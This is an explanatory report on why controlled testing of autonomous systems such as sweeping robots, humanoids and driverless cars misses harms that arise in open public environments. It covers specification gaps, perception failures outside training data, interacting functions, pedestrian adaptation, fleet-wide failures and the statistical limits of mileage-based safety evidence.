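# Autonomous systems among people: why controlled testing misses harms that appear in open environments

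## How autonomous systems are tested, and what changes when they work among people

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions in the physical world without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, pavement robots and some cleaning machines. Makers test these systems before release, mostly under conditions they choose themselves, and each industry judges the results by its own rules. The machines then work among people, weather, traffic and other machines, where they cause some harm in situations that the tests didn't include.

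A robot arm in a car factory welds behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. A sweeping robot at the main railway station in Ulm, in southern Germany, cleans a pedestrian underpass while travellers walk through it. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this robot, a litter-collecting robot in a park and a talking robot in a library. The sweeper runs parallel to a wall, about two metres out, and turns on the spot at the end of its path. The turn leaves a passage only about 60 centimetres wide between the robot and the wall, and a traveller with a suitcase may already be entering that passage.

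The arm works in a controlled environment, where the operator fixes the layout, the tasks and people's access. The sweeper works in an open environment, where people, objects and conditions vary in ways the operator does not control and cannot fully list. The distinction depends more on the surroundings than on the machine's intelligence. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls the factory robot automated rather than autonomous, because its operator strictly controls what it can encounter and engineers can therefore predict everything it will do. The sweeper also follows a stored plan, but that plan cannot specify in advance who will be in its way.

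Outdoors, the closest equivalent to a fence is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, road types) for which engineers design a system. A maker might limit a driverless car to certain streets, in daylight, below a certain speed. These limits don't control what else enters those streets, so a mattress in the road or a child chasing a dog falls inside the domain even if no one anticipated it. The idea comes from the car industry, where roads give the surroundings some structure. Leahy and colleagues want a formal equivalent for places such as people's homes, which vary in other ways.

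Engineers also distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which establishes that the system and the specification itself are right for the real use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, phrases the two questions as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A sweeper could stop short of every obstacle, as specified, and still block a narrow exit during an evacuation, because the specification didn't cover evacuations. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), by Poddey, Brade and other engineers at Bosch, treats this as the central difficulty. It points out that every specification rests on assumptions, many of them unstated, and that a system can pass every check against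 its specification and still fail at the job.

### Why the fence works

A fence protects people by keeping them away from the robot arm, so the arm does not need to recognise a person, predict where one will step, or tell a child from a trolley. The safety system only has to detect an open gate, which a switch can do. The fence also protects people from mistakes in the arm's program, because an arm that swings the wrong way in an empty cell damages only equipment.

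Keeping a fenced robot safe requires repeated checks, which the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, sets out in its technical manual. The arm's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, but a new model of part can change how it moves. The manual says employers should check periodically that the conditions of use still match the original installation, and that the arm still stops as quickly as the safety distances require. Two fenced cells with identical equipment in the same plant each need their own risk assessment, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

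Fences do not prevent every accident. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, programming, testing and repair, when people often have to be within the arm's reach. In one accident, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was still in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. These accidents fit the explanation of why fences work, because the harm came when the separation ended. For jobs that keep a person inside with the power on, the manual limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second and allows it to move only while the worker holds a three-position switch in its middle setting.

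### What falls away outside the cell

Without the fence, other assumptions also fail, including several that industrial test procedures never state. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the procedures assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks of their workplace, and that they consider harm to one person at a time. The test objects reflect this. To check whether a sensor can detect a person, engineers use cylinders and cones in place of bodies and limbs, some of them wrapped in a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light falling on it, like black corduroy trousers. For driverless industrial trucks, two cylinders represent a person standing and a person lying down. These are demanding tests of a sensor, but they do not show how a system responds when someone runs after a ball. Public places contain children and elderly people who do not know the risks and cannot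 get out of the way in time. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) adds passers-by who share the space but never meant to deal with a robot.

Open environments also lack the known objects and fixed tasks of controlled tests. The litter robot looks for cigarette butts and bottle caps. On a test patch with artificial grass in Stuttgart, it missed seven items in each of two runs, mostly objects outside its usual range, such as rubber bands and cable ties. On a public lawn in Munich, it missed seven of the 23 items that the testers had planted, mainly because it steered around people, as it should, and so never covered some of the ground where litter lay. On a gravel patch where nobody got in its way, it picked up all 15 items. In Munich, the software also mistook rotten leaves for cigarette butts and included them in its count of collected litter.

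None of this hurt anyone, but Memmesheimer and colleagues describe indirect hazards that people testing a robot in a factory would have no reason to check for. A litter robot might collect somebody's medical supplies, or push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers.

Walking robots are also hard to stop safely. Factory safety relies on cutting the power, which makes most factory machines safe but would make a walking robot fall. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens put a two-legged robot in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side and an emergency stop button. Established methods covered everything up to the moment when the stop command left the safety controller. Nobody could certify what came next, because the robot can only stand still if its balancing software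 keeps working. A humanoid also can't stop safely at every moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a set of states from which a backup controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable pose. Outside that set, the emergency stop may come too late. A drone in flight has the same difficulty, and a car that halts in a live traffic lane has a milder form of it.

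A factory also has someone responsible nearby, and OSHA's list of measures for employers includes both supervision and training. Drivers using an assistance function play a similar role, since they watch it continuously and can take over. Full automation, as Poddey and colleagues observe, moves the driver's responsibility for safe operation to the machine's developers and distributors, who are elsewhere when it fails. A passer-by who finds a robot stalled across the pavement has no training and no authority over it, and may not know whom to call.

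### Why each sector tests for itself

Regulators wrote testing rules separately for each industry, usually with that industry's accidents in mind. OSHA (1987) issued guidance on factory robots because it feared that injuries would rise without adequate guarding and training. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency each regulate their own area.

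Working habits differ just as much between sectors. *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), by the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 43 British engineering organisations, compares road, rail, sea and air. Developers of trial driverless cars could change the software and load it onto a test fleet in six hours. On the railway, a change reportedly took eight weeks to develop and another 17 to check for functional safety. A single procedure would suit neither sector, and few people want one. According to the Centre's *Autonomous systems* (2023), regulators and engineers at a 2022 workshop agreed that general principles help but that sectors would still need their own standards. They also noted that nothing obliged regulators to work together across sectors.

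Separate national approval regimes can duplicate work. The British defence ministry reportedly tested an Airbus Zephyr drone in Australia because permission was hard to get at home. British authorities then did not recognise the Australian assessment, and a new clearance process doubled the cost and effort. The National Engineering Policy Centre uses this case to argue for common standards, and much of the duplication was probably wasteful. Still, a regulator has some reason to ask whether results from Australian airspace also hold in Britain.

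A pass in any of these regimes shows only that a particular version of a machine met stated criteria under stated conditions. For learned software, Dstl advises that tests mostly give confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that developers need to test again whenever they change any of them. The National Engineering Policy Centre also warns that components tested in isolation do not represent the whole system, because integration creates new dependencies between them. Concluding from a set of passes that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use requires an argument, which engineers call a safety case.

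The habit of treating all this as one subject has several origins. One is a briefing that the National Engineering Policy Centre published in August 2020, out of a project it had launched the year before. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which leads the Centre, summarised six challenges that recur across sectors:

- Technical: developers need new methods of verification and validation, alongside simulation and real-world trials.
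- Professional responsibility: engineers need standards and codes of practice that evolve with experience.
- Regulation: the system has to connect the regulators of many sectors.
- Oversight: someone must settle liability and authority, and judge whether the benefits of a system justify its uncertainty and risk.
- Public acceptance: the public should have more involvement before deployment.
- Ethics: the design process needs open, collective ways to resolve uncertainty and to make up for the lack of human oversight.

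Nick Jennings, who chaired the working group, said that "we have generally worked out how to automate processes safely" and that handing over complex decisions creates the new problems. This is close to the contrast between the arm and the sweeper. The six headings came out of consultation with engineers, regulators, policymakers and members of the public, so they show where informed people expected trouble, not how often it occurs. Before the briefing, *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems*, by Lane, Bisset and colleagues, had already treated certification, security, public trust and skills as issues for the field as a whole, drawing on an expert panel that met in London in 2016.

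### The central claim, weak and strong

One difficulty runs through all these sectors. A test supports conclusions only about conditions like those tested, and an open environment keeps supplying others.

No two days in an underpass are identical, and testing would be pointless if every difference mattered. Which differences matter depends on the machine. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may affect a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to it unless it has a heat sensor. Each design therefore needs its own list of relevant conditions, and any such list will be incomplete. The surroundings also keep changing after release, so they conclude that nobody can finish validation once and for all. Leahy and colleagues add that the machine itself sometimes changes the place it works in.

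Performance can differ between controlled and public settings even in friendly trials. In a closed-off part of the Ulm underpass, the sweeper removed all ten coffee spills, but in a later run under public conditions it spread the coffee over the floor. Each result comes from a single run, and nobody recorded the exact software versions, so the cause is unknown. Performance does not always get worse in public settings; the library robot's score for a successful conversation rose from 35.7% in the laboratory to 43.2% in the city library, though each score comes from one conversation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic case, in which engineers checked a robotic gripper for catching space debris against 20 written requirements. The physical testbed exposed hardware limits where the simulation had looked satisfactory.

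The weak form of the claim, that any feasible test programme will miss some harms, is hard to dispute. Poddey and colleagues accept that no complex system in an open environment will ever be free of all risk, and aim instead for one without unreasonable risk. A machine can meet that aim, and be much safer than the person it replaces, while still doing harm that nobody foresaw.

The fact that controlled testing misses some harms does not show that it tells us little about safety in open environments. That stronger claim also requires untested conditions to account for a large share of the harm. Some expert opinion leans towards the stronger claim. The National Engineering Policy Centre reports that a 2022 workshop concluded that the hazard analyses many regulators rely on are likely to be "unpredictably wrong" for all but trivial autonomous systems. But that judgement was more about analysis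 on paper than about tests.

Invented figures can show how much depends on that premise. Suppose a machine spends a share *p* of its working hours in conditions unlike any in its tests, and that its hourly rate of harm is *r* in familiar conditions and *s* in unfamiliar ones. Its overall rate is then (1 − *p*)*r* + *ps*. Good tests provide an estimate of *r* but very little information about *p* or *s*. Suppose one hour in a thousand is unfamiliar. If *s* is ten times *r*, the overall rate is less than 1% higher than *r*, so the tests were an excellent guide. If *s* is ten thousand times *r*, the overall rate is about eleven times the rate estimated from the tests.

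The weak form holds in both cases, but the strong form is persuasive only in the second. A ratio of ten thousand can arise as developers make a machine safer in the conditions they know. This lowers *r*, and unless *s* falls with it, a growing share of the remaining harm comes from conditions that nobody tested.

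## What engineering theory says about where unexpected behaviour comes from

Harm in untested conditions has at least five sources. The written requirements may leave a situation out, or a learned perception system may receive input unlike its training data. Functions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. People may change their behaviour around the machine, and a single cause may affect a whole fleet at once. Accidents often involve more than one of these sources, but fixing one may not fix another.

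### What the requirements leave out

People want a driverless car to drive as a careful person would. Engineers have to turn that wish into written requirements, such as speeds and minimum distances, and lose some of its meaning in the process. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between the intended and the specified behaviour the semantic gap. They give three causes: the surroundings are complex and unpredictable; the system is too, especially where it deals with people and other machines; and decisions pass from a person to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context. For example, a delivery driver knows to keep clear of an ambulance crew loading a patient, but the developers of a delivery robot have to anticipate that situation and write a requirement for it.

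*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical driverless car passing a row of parked vehicles on a city street as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The description of the car's operating conditions includes parked vehicles and pedestrians but omits hidden areas from which a pedestrian might appear. The car is therefore not required to slow down before the pedestrian is in view, and it would still pass verification.

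Hand-written rules have this weakness as much as learned software does. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* lists an incomplete rulebook among the reasons driverless vehicles end up in scenarios their designers did not account for.

### How a system can cause harm with nothing broken

In the parked-car case, the brakes, sensors and computer all work as designed. ISO 26262, an older car safety standard, would not help much because it deals with faults in electrical and electronic parts. Engineers using it model how faults spread through the car and add protection against the dangerous ones.

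ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works but the intended function, or the way engineers built it, isn't good enough. These hazards can come from the limits of sensors and learned software, or from misuse that developers could have foreseen. The standard calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness "triggering conditions". Examples include a hidden pedestrian and low sun shining into a camera.

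Developers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four groups:

- Known and not hazardous: ordinary driving that the system handles well.
- Known and hazardous: low sun, for example. Developers improve the design or restrict where and when the car may drive.
- Unknown and hazardous: developers search for these through analysis, simulation and driving, so that they can treat them as known.
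- Unknown and not hazardous: these do no harm, but nobody can tell them apart from the hazardous ones in advance.

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups and then argue that what remains of the unknown one is unlikely enough to accept. Burton and McDermid doubt that this argument can be very strong, because the standard doesn't say what probability would be low enough and complex systems will always have some unknown triggering conditions. Combinations of conditions are the hardest to predict. It is easy to guess that low sun will impair a camera, but few people would think of low sun on a wet road just after the software has restarted. Burton and McDermid therefore want systems that can also handle events nobody listed. A simple example would be a car that slows down whenever its sensors disagree, whatever the reason.

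### Looking for unsafe commands

Several older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace it back to combinations of faults. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, even if the equipment issuing them is working correctly.

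Applied to the parked cars, the analysis starts from the loss to avoid, an injured pedestrian, and the hazard that leads to it, a car moving too fast to stop in time. The analyst then draws the control loop. The driving software is the controller, and it sends speed commands to the car. Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, send information back. From this the software maintains an estimate of what is on the road, which STPA calls the process model. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

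| Way in which the command to slow down can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car passes the parked vehicles at 50 km/h |
| The software gives it in the wrong context | The car brakes hard for an empty gap with a lorry close behind |
| The timing is wrong | The car brakes only once the pedestrian is in view |
| The duration is wrong | The car speeds up after one child has crossed, while a second is following |

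The analyst looks for causes for each row. In the first, the process model may treat space that the sensors can't see as empty. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the faster car hits them even with flawless detection and brakes. The analyst would add a requirement that the car must always be able to stop short of any place from which a hidden person could emerge. Nolte and colleagues propose much the same remedy. They would add hidden areas to the car's model of the world, require the car to respond to road users it can't see and, if perception is learned, label hidden areas in the training data.

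STPA can also cover managers, who control engineers through targets, and regulators, who control companies through permits. Both may act on a mistaken understanding of the system. As far as Burton and McDermid know, analyses of automated driving have covered only the vehicle and its human operators. They also point out that an analyst can only find interactions among the things in the diagram. If nobody thinks of the hidden pedestrian when drawing it, the four questions in the table are unlikely to help.

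### Perception outside its training data

Developers train a model to recognise pedestrians from labelled examples instead of writing rules, and the model's behaviour is least certain where examples were few. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may not have learned it from a handful of images. A model can also fail to learn a sign because of how developers configured its training. The last two cases are more difficult for an operator because the car is within its operational design domain.

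A mismatch between training conditions and use is called a distribution shift. In the most common textbook form, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. If developers train a model on daytime images and a company uses it at night, the correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the images are darker and have less contrast. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including worn sensor mountings that vibrate, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and gaps in the data where collecting examples would be too expensive or too dangerous. For example, it would be too dangerous to stage a toddler running in front of a moving car to get training images.

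Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured how well eight published pedestrian detectors find different groups of people. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children in four sets of street images, leaving out anyone who was very small in the picture or mostly hidden. On average the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children. At night the figures rose to 37.72% and 63.20%, although the one all-night set had only 68 labelled children. Detection was significantly worse for children in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and image set. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), had also found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children.

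Cascade R-CNN, one of the best detectors, missed only 5.12% of adults but 26.57% of children, about five times the rate. Improvements in detection had evidently helped adults, the most common pedestrians, more than children.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The researchers suspect size, since children fill fewer pixels and detectors are generally worse at finding small objects. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, and if children were similarly rare in the training images, that could also have contributed. The study didn't separate the two explanations. It also tested research models on single camera images, whereas a commercial driverless car usually combines several sensors and has many chances to detect the same person. If each image were an independent chance, a detector that misses 26% of children would miss the same child in ten consecutive images about once in 700,000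 cases. But a child who is small, distant or badly lit in one image is usually still so in the next, so the true rate could be far higher.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A shift would do less harm if the machine could detect unfamiliar input and slow down. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, built a demanding test of it from real lidar recordings. They chose objects that did not occur in the training data, such as chairs, buckets and a computer monitor. They placed these on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end watching for traffic, and drove a sensor-equipped car towards them. A single scan has around 100,000 points, of which perhaps a few dozen belong to the strange object.

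The best of five existing methods reached an average precision of 5.17%, where 100% would mean ranking every point on a strange object above every ordinary point. In one scan, the model labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

A year later, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the score on the same test to 61.31%. They created artificial anomalies by turning patches of road in ordinary scans into irregular bumps, and trained the model to treat the bumps as unknown. They also corrected for common categories, such as road and buildings, dominating the data.

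The results for whole objects are more mixed. The new method correctly outlined 25.58% of the strange objects, slightly fewer than the 26.14% that one of the simplest older methods managed, but it raised far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that the older method reported about 89 false objects for every correct one, and the new method about 1.5. This is a large gain, because a car that kept braking for nothing would be unusable. The test is strict about outlines, and a car might well brake for an object it had outlined badly, but the new method still failed the test on about three quarters of the objects.

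The method had outlined 50.50% of the objects in a smaller set of recordings, which the researchers used to compare versions of it. The older methods scored about the same on both sets, so the final test was probably not much harder overall. Some design choices may have suited the objects in the smaller set. If so, even a test made to contain unexpected objects becomes a weaker measure of how a system handles the unexpected once developers use it to make design choices.

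Many detectors check whether an input produces unusual internal features or a low-confidence prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this differs from checking whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, and that the difference causes errors these methods can't remove. The chair example fits this account, because the model's prediction was confident and wrong.

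A system can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. A self-driving car may handle an oddly painted van but miss a child on an ordinary street. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting errors.

A more direct approach is to predict the errors themselves. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, and counted a failure when the planned path was too far from the reference path. The test compared randomly chosen pairs of one failed and one successful moment. A monitor that used the planner's internal state ranked the failed moment as riskier 86.8% of the time, while one that used only the planned path, the car's own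 motion and the driving command did so 92.4% of the time. Outsiders could in principle produce such warnings without access to the model's internals, but the study leaves open whether a warning would come early enough for the car to respond.

### Functions that conflict

Burton and McDermid use "systemic failure" to mean a failure that comes from interactions among a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings. A machine with 20 functions needs 20 tests to check each function once, but it has 190 pairs of functions and 1,140 groups of three. Each of these combinations may behave differently in rain, in traffic or on a hill.

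*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes such a conflict in a small passenger vehicle being prepared for an experiment. The vehicle used a depth camera to build a map and find its position. People walking through the picture would have disturbed the map, so the software removed them from the depth images. The standard obstacle-avoidance software used those same images to decide when to stop. Each function was sensible on its own, but together they meant the vehicle could drive into a person its camera had already detected. Soni and Fox noticed this in advance and gave the passenger a switch that cut power to the motors when released. Interacting functions also led robotaxis to drive past stopped school buses, a problem that came to light only on public roads.

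The interaction can also involve a human operator. Burton and McDermid describe a driver and an automated system that make conflicting decisions because each has a different or incomplete picture of the road. Testing the software or the driver alone would not expose this conflict.

### People who adapt to the machine

Test procedures usually fix what the people in them do, but in open environments people learn what they can get away with around a machine. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Adam Millard-Ball (2016) used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, to predict how pedestrians might behave around driverless cars. At an ordinary crossing the pedestrian usually gives way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, and it follows the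 law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity", as he puts it, as long as the car has enough distance to brake.

Stepping out in front of a car is worthwhile for a pedestrian when *w* > *qL*, where *w* is the value of not having to wait, *L* is the loss from a collision and *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop. Suppose stepping out saves 10 seconds and the pedestrian would give up 10 million seconds to avoid being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile once *q* falls below one in a million. A safer car lowers *q*, so more people will step into the road, and most of them will be unharmed. But *q* also depends on distance. Someone who has seen a hundred cars stop may step out 10 metres in front of one travelling at 50 km/h, where *q* is much higher.

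Millard-Ball's model is a thought experiment, and he had not tried it out himself at the time, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*. It also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, which draws on his article. While both kinds of car share the road, people may keep waiting to be sure. Surveys give the model some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. However, stated intentions are weak evidence of what people do in traffic.

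Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle, which approached from the side at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The volunteers had to take small steps, one per floor tile, which slowed them to a similar pace. At each decision, the vehicle's software chose randomly between full and half speed, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model, so that nobody could count on it to yield.

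Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. It is more telling that the participants seemed to have little fear of a collision. Their behaviour fitted a model in which a collision or near miss was as bad for them as a three-second delay. At such low speeds a bump would hardly have hurt, and they knew that the passenger could stop the vehicle.

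The passenger had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. The number is small, but in these cases a protective measure produced the behaviour it was meant to guard against. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to study such behaviour, because ethics rules require the safeguard that changes it.

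Observations outside the laboratory suggest that most people are more considerate than the model implies. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), 36% of pedestrians changed their path around the vehicle and another 13% moved aside for it. A few stepped onto the lawn to give it more room. The most common reaction, at 42%, was to stare. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that studies of robots in public repeatedly find bystanders doing "accommodation work", such as clearing a space or adjusting to the robot's movements. This behaviour may change as the novelty wears off. It can also make a robot that depends on people stepping aside look competent until it meets someone who can't, such as a person with a white cane.

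### One cause, many machines

Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently. But the cars in a fleet may all run the same software, rely on the same maps and call the same support centre, so one problem can affect many of them at once.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each with a one in a thousand chance of stalling in any given hour. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each hour, and more than five stalling in the same hour is very rare. If the stalls all come from one shared cause, no cars stall most of the time, but about once every thousand hours all 1,000 stop together, blocking streets and fire engines. The average number of stalls is the same in both cases, and testing a single car could not tell them apart.

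The robotaxi company Cruise relied on this kind of shared support in San Francisco in 2023. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), staff at one centre in Arizona monitored its cars and helped only when a car's software requested it. When an event such as the power cut that darkened traffic lights in San Francisco causes many cars to request help at once, staff at such a centre have to handle all the requests in the same few minutes.

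Regulators and companies may also respond to the fleet as a whole. After a Cruise robotaxi failed to give way to a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles limited the number of cars the company could run. That makes sense when every car has the same software, because a fault found in one car is probably present in the others. Nolte and colleagues expect a company with a good safety culture to ground its fleet in severe cases. Shared software also means that one correction can reach every car, which is impossible with a city's human drivers.

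### Is machine learning the problem, or the open environment?

Engineers disagree about how much of this is new. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless vehicles, has argued that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The V is a common picture of careful development, in which engineers break the requirements into smaller and smaller pieces on the way down, then test each piece, and finally the whole, against the matching requirement on the way up. Good work on the way down gives them reason to expect a safe system before testing begins, and the tests check that expectation. A learned component has training examples instead of detailed requirements, and nobody can inspect its parameters to check that they correctly define, say, a pedestrian.

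Nolte and colleagues reply that the open environment had already undermined this process. In their parked-car case, the requirement about hidden areas is missing whether programmers write rules or train a network. They accept that learned software adds its own difficulties. Engineers can't readily explain its outputs, a slight change in the input can greatly change the output, and safety depends on how well the data cover the possible situations. But they object to treating "AI" and "non-AI" safety as separate subjects, because both need the same careful study of where the machine will work. Their position paper offers an argument and an illustration, but no measurements.

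An open environment can cause trouble without any learning. The cleaning robot in the Ulm underpass followed a stored plan, and its turn still left travellers too little room. Learned software also makes errors in familiar conditions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) puts the misclassification rate for common tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. Burton and McDermid mention regulatory targets of around one hazardous event in ten million hours. The units differ and most misclassifications do no harm, but the gap is too large to close by improving the classifier alone. Testers in a closed setting can at least measure the error rate and contain the consequences with a fence or a second sensor, but the measured rate may not hold in an open setting.

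Nolte and colleagues therefore seem right that the problem begins with the environment. Koopman's side has a good case that learning makes it harder to manage, since no improvement in the written requirements would have stopped the system from confidently mislabelling the chair. The two factors are also hard to separate in practice, because developers turn to learned perception when the surroundings are too varied for anyone to write the rules, and a company that abandoned learning would still have to write them. Even with a perfect pedestrian detector, the car would still pass parked vans at 50 km/h unless the company revised its requirements.

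## What statistics says about how much testing is enough

Testers can't list every situation an autonomous vehicle will meet, but they can measure how far it drives without hurting anyone. If future driving resembles the test, they can use that distance to estimate the highest rate of harm the vehicle is likely to have. A few million miles are enough for a useful estimate of injuries. Deaths are so rare that estimating their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, and even a fleet that has driven that far may have missed most of the rare situations that could make it fail.

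### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *λ* of being in a serious-injury crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of driving *n* miles without such a crash is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−*λn*) when *λ* is small. The 95% upper bound on *λ* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting exp(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound after *n* miles with no such crash is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

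The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones, which have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles in the areas it serves. A new driverless car would need to drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million, miles without such a crash to show that it does better. The US average in recent years is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the same calculation for that rate gives 250 million miles without a death.

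These figures mean that a car with a worse rate than people would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. They don't mean that a car with a clean record has a 95% probability of being safer than people. Good cars often fail such a test too. One that is twice as safe as the human benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and even one that is ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for one serious-injury crash, but then the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the 14 million miles become about 23 million.

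The best-known calculation of this kind came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used US rates for human drivers to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to answer three questions.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
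|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three. For the middle row, a count of *x* events varies randomly by about √*x*, so the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 events, and at the death rate for human driving, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. In the bottom row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. For a 5% improvement, the distance for deaths would rise from 11 billion to 215 billion miles.

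A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. In a mailing-list exchange about the RAND figures, the software researcher Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had already driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million.

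Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A large fleet can show how safe the vehicles are once it is operating, but the public carries the risk in the meantime. He compared the decision to certifying a new type of airliner. Regulators know from the records that most types have had few accidents, but they still have to judge whether the new one will be an exception.

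### The older limits from aviation

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested driverless cars. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is a 10⁻⁹ probability of an accident per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The human death rate on American roads is a much easier target. At 25 miles an hour, it is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aviation target.

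Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, and found that these models still required excessive testing.

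They came to the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will not fail together. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers could check each version's failure rate with a few hundred thousand hours of testing. But to check that the failures are independent at this level, they would have to watch for joint failures, which again takes billions of hours.

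In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a period of safe operation should raise anyone's confidence. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the next *t* hours will also pass without one. So 5,000 hours of test flights without a failure are reassuring about the next 5,000 hours but give almost no support to a claim about a billion. As Strigini summarises their argument, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to what a maker could already claim, and makers' other evidence was not strong enough to make such claims plausible.

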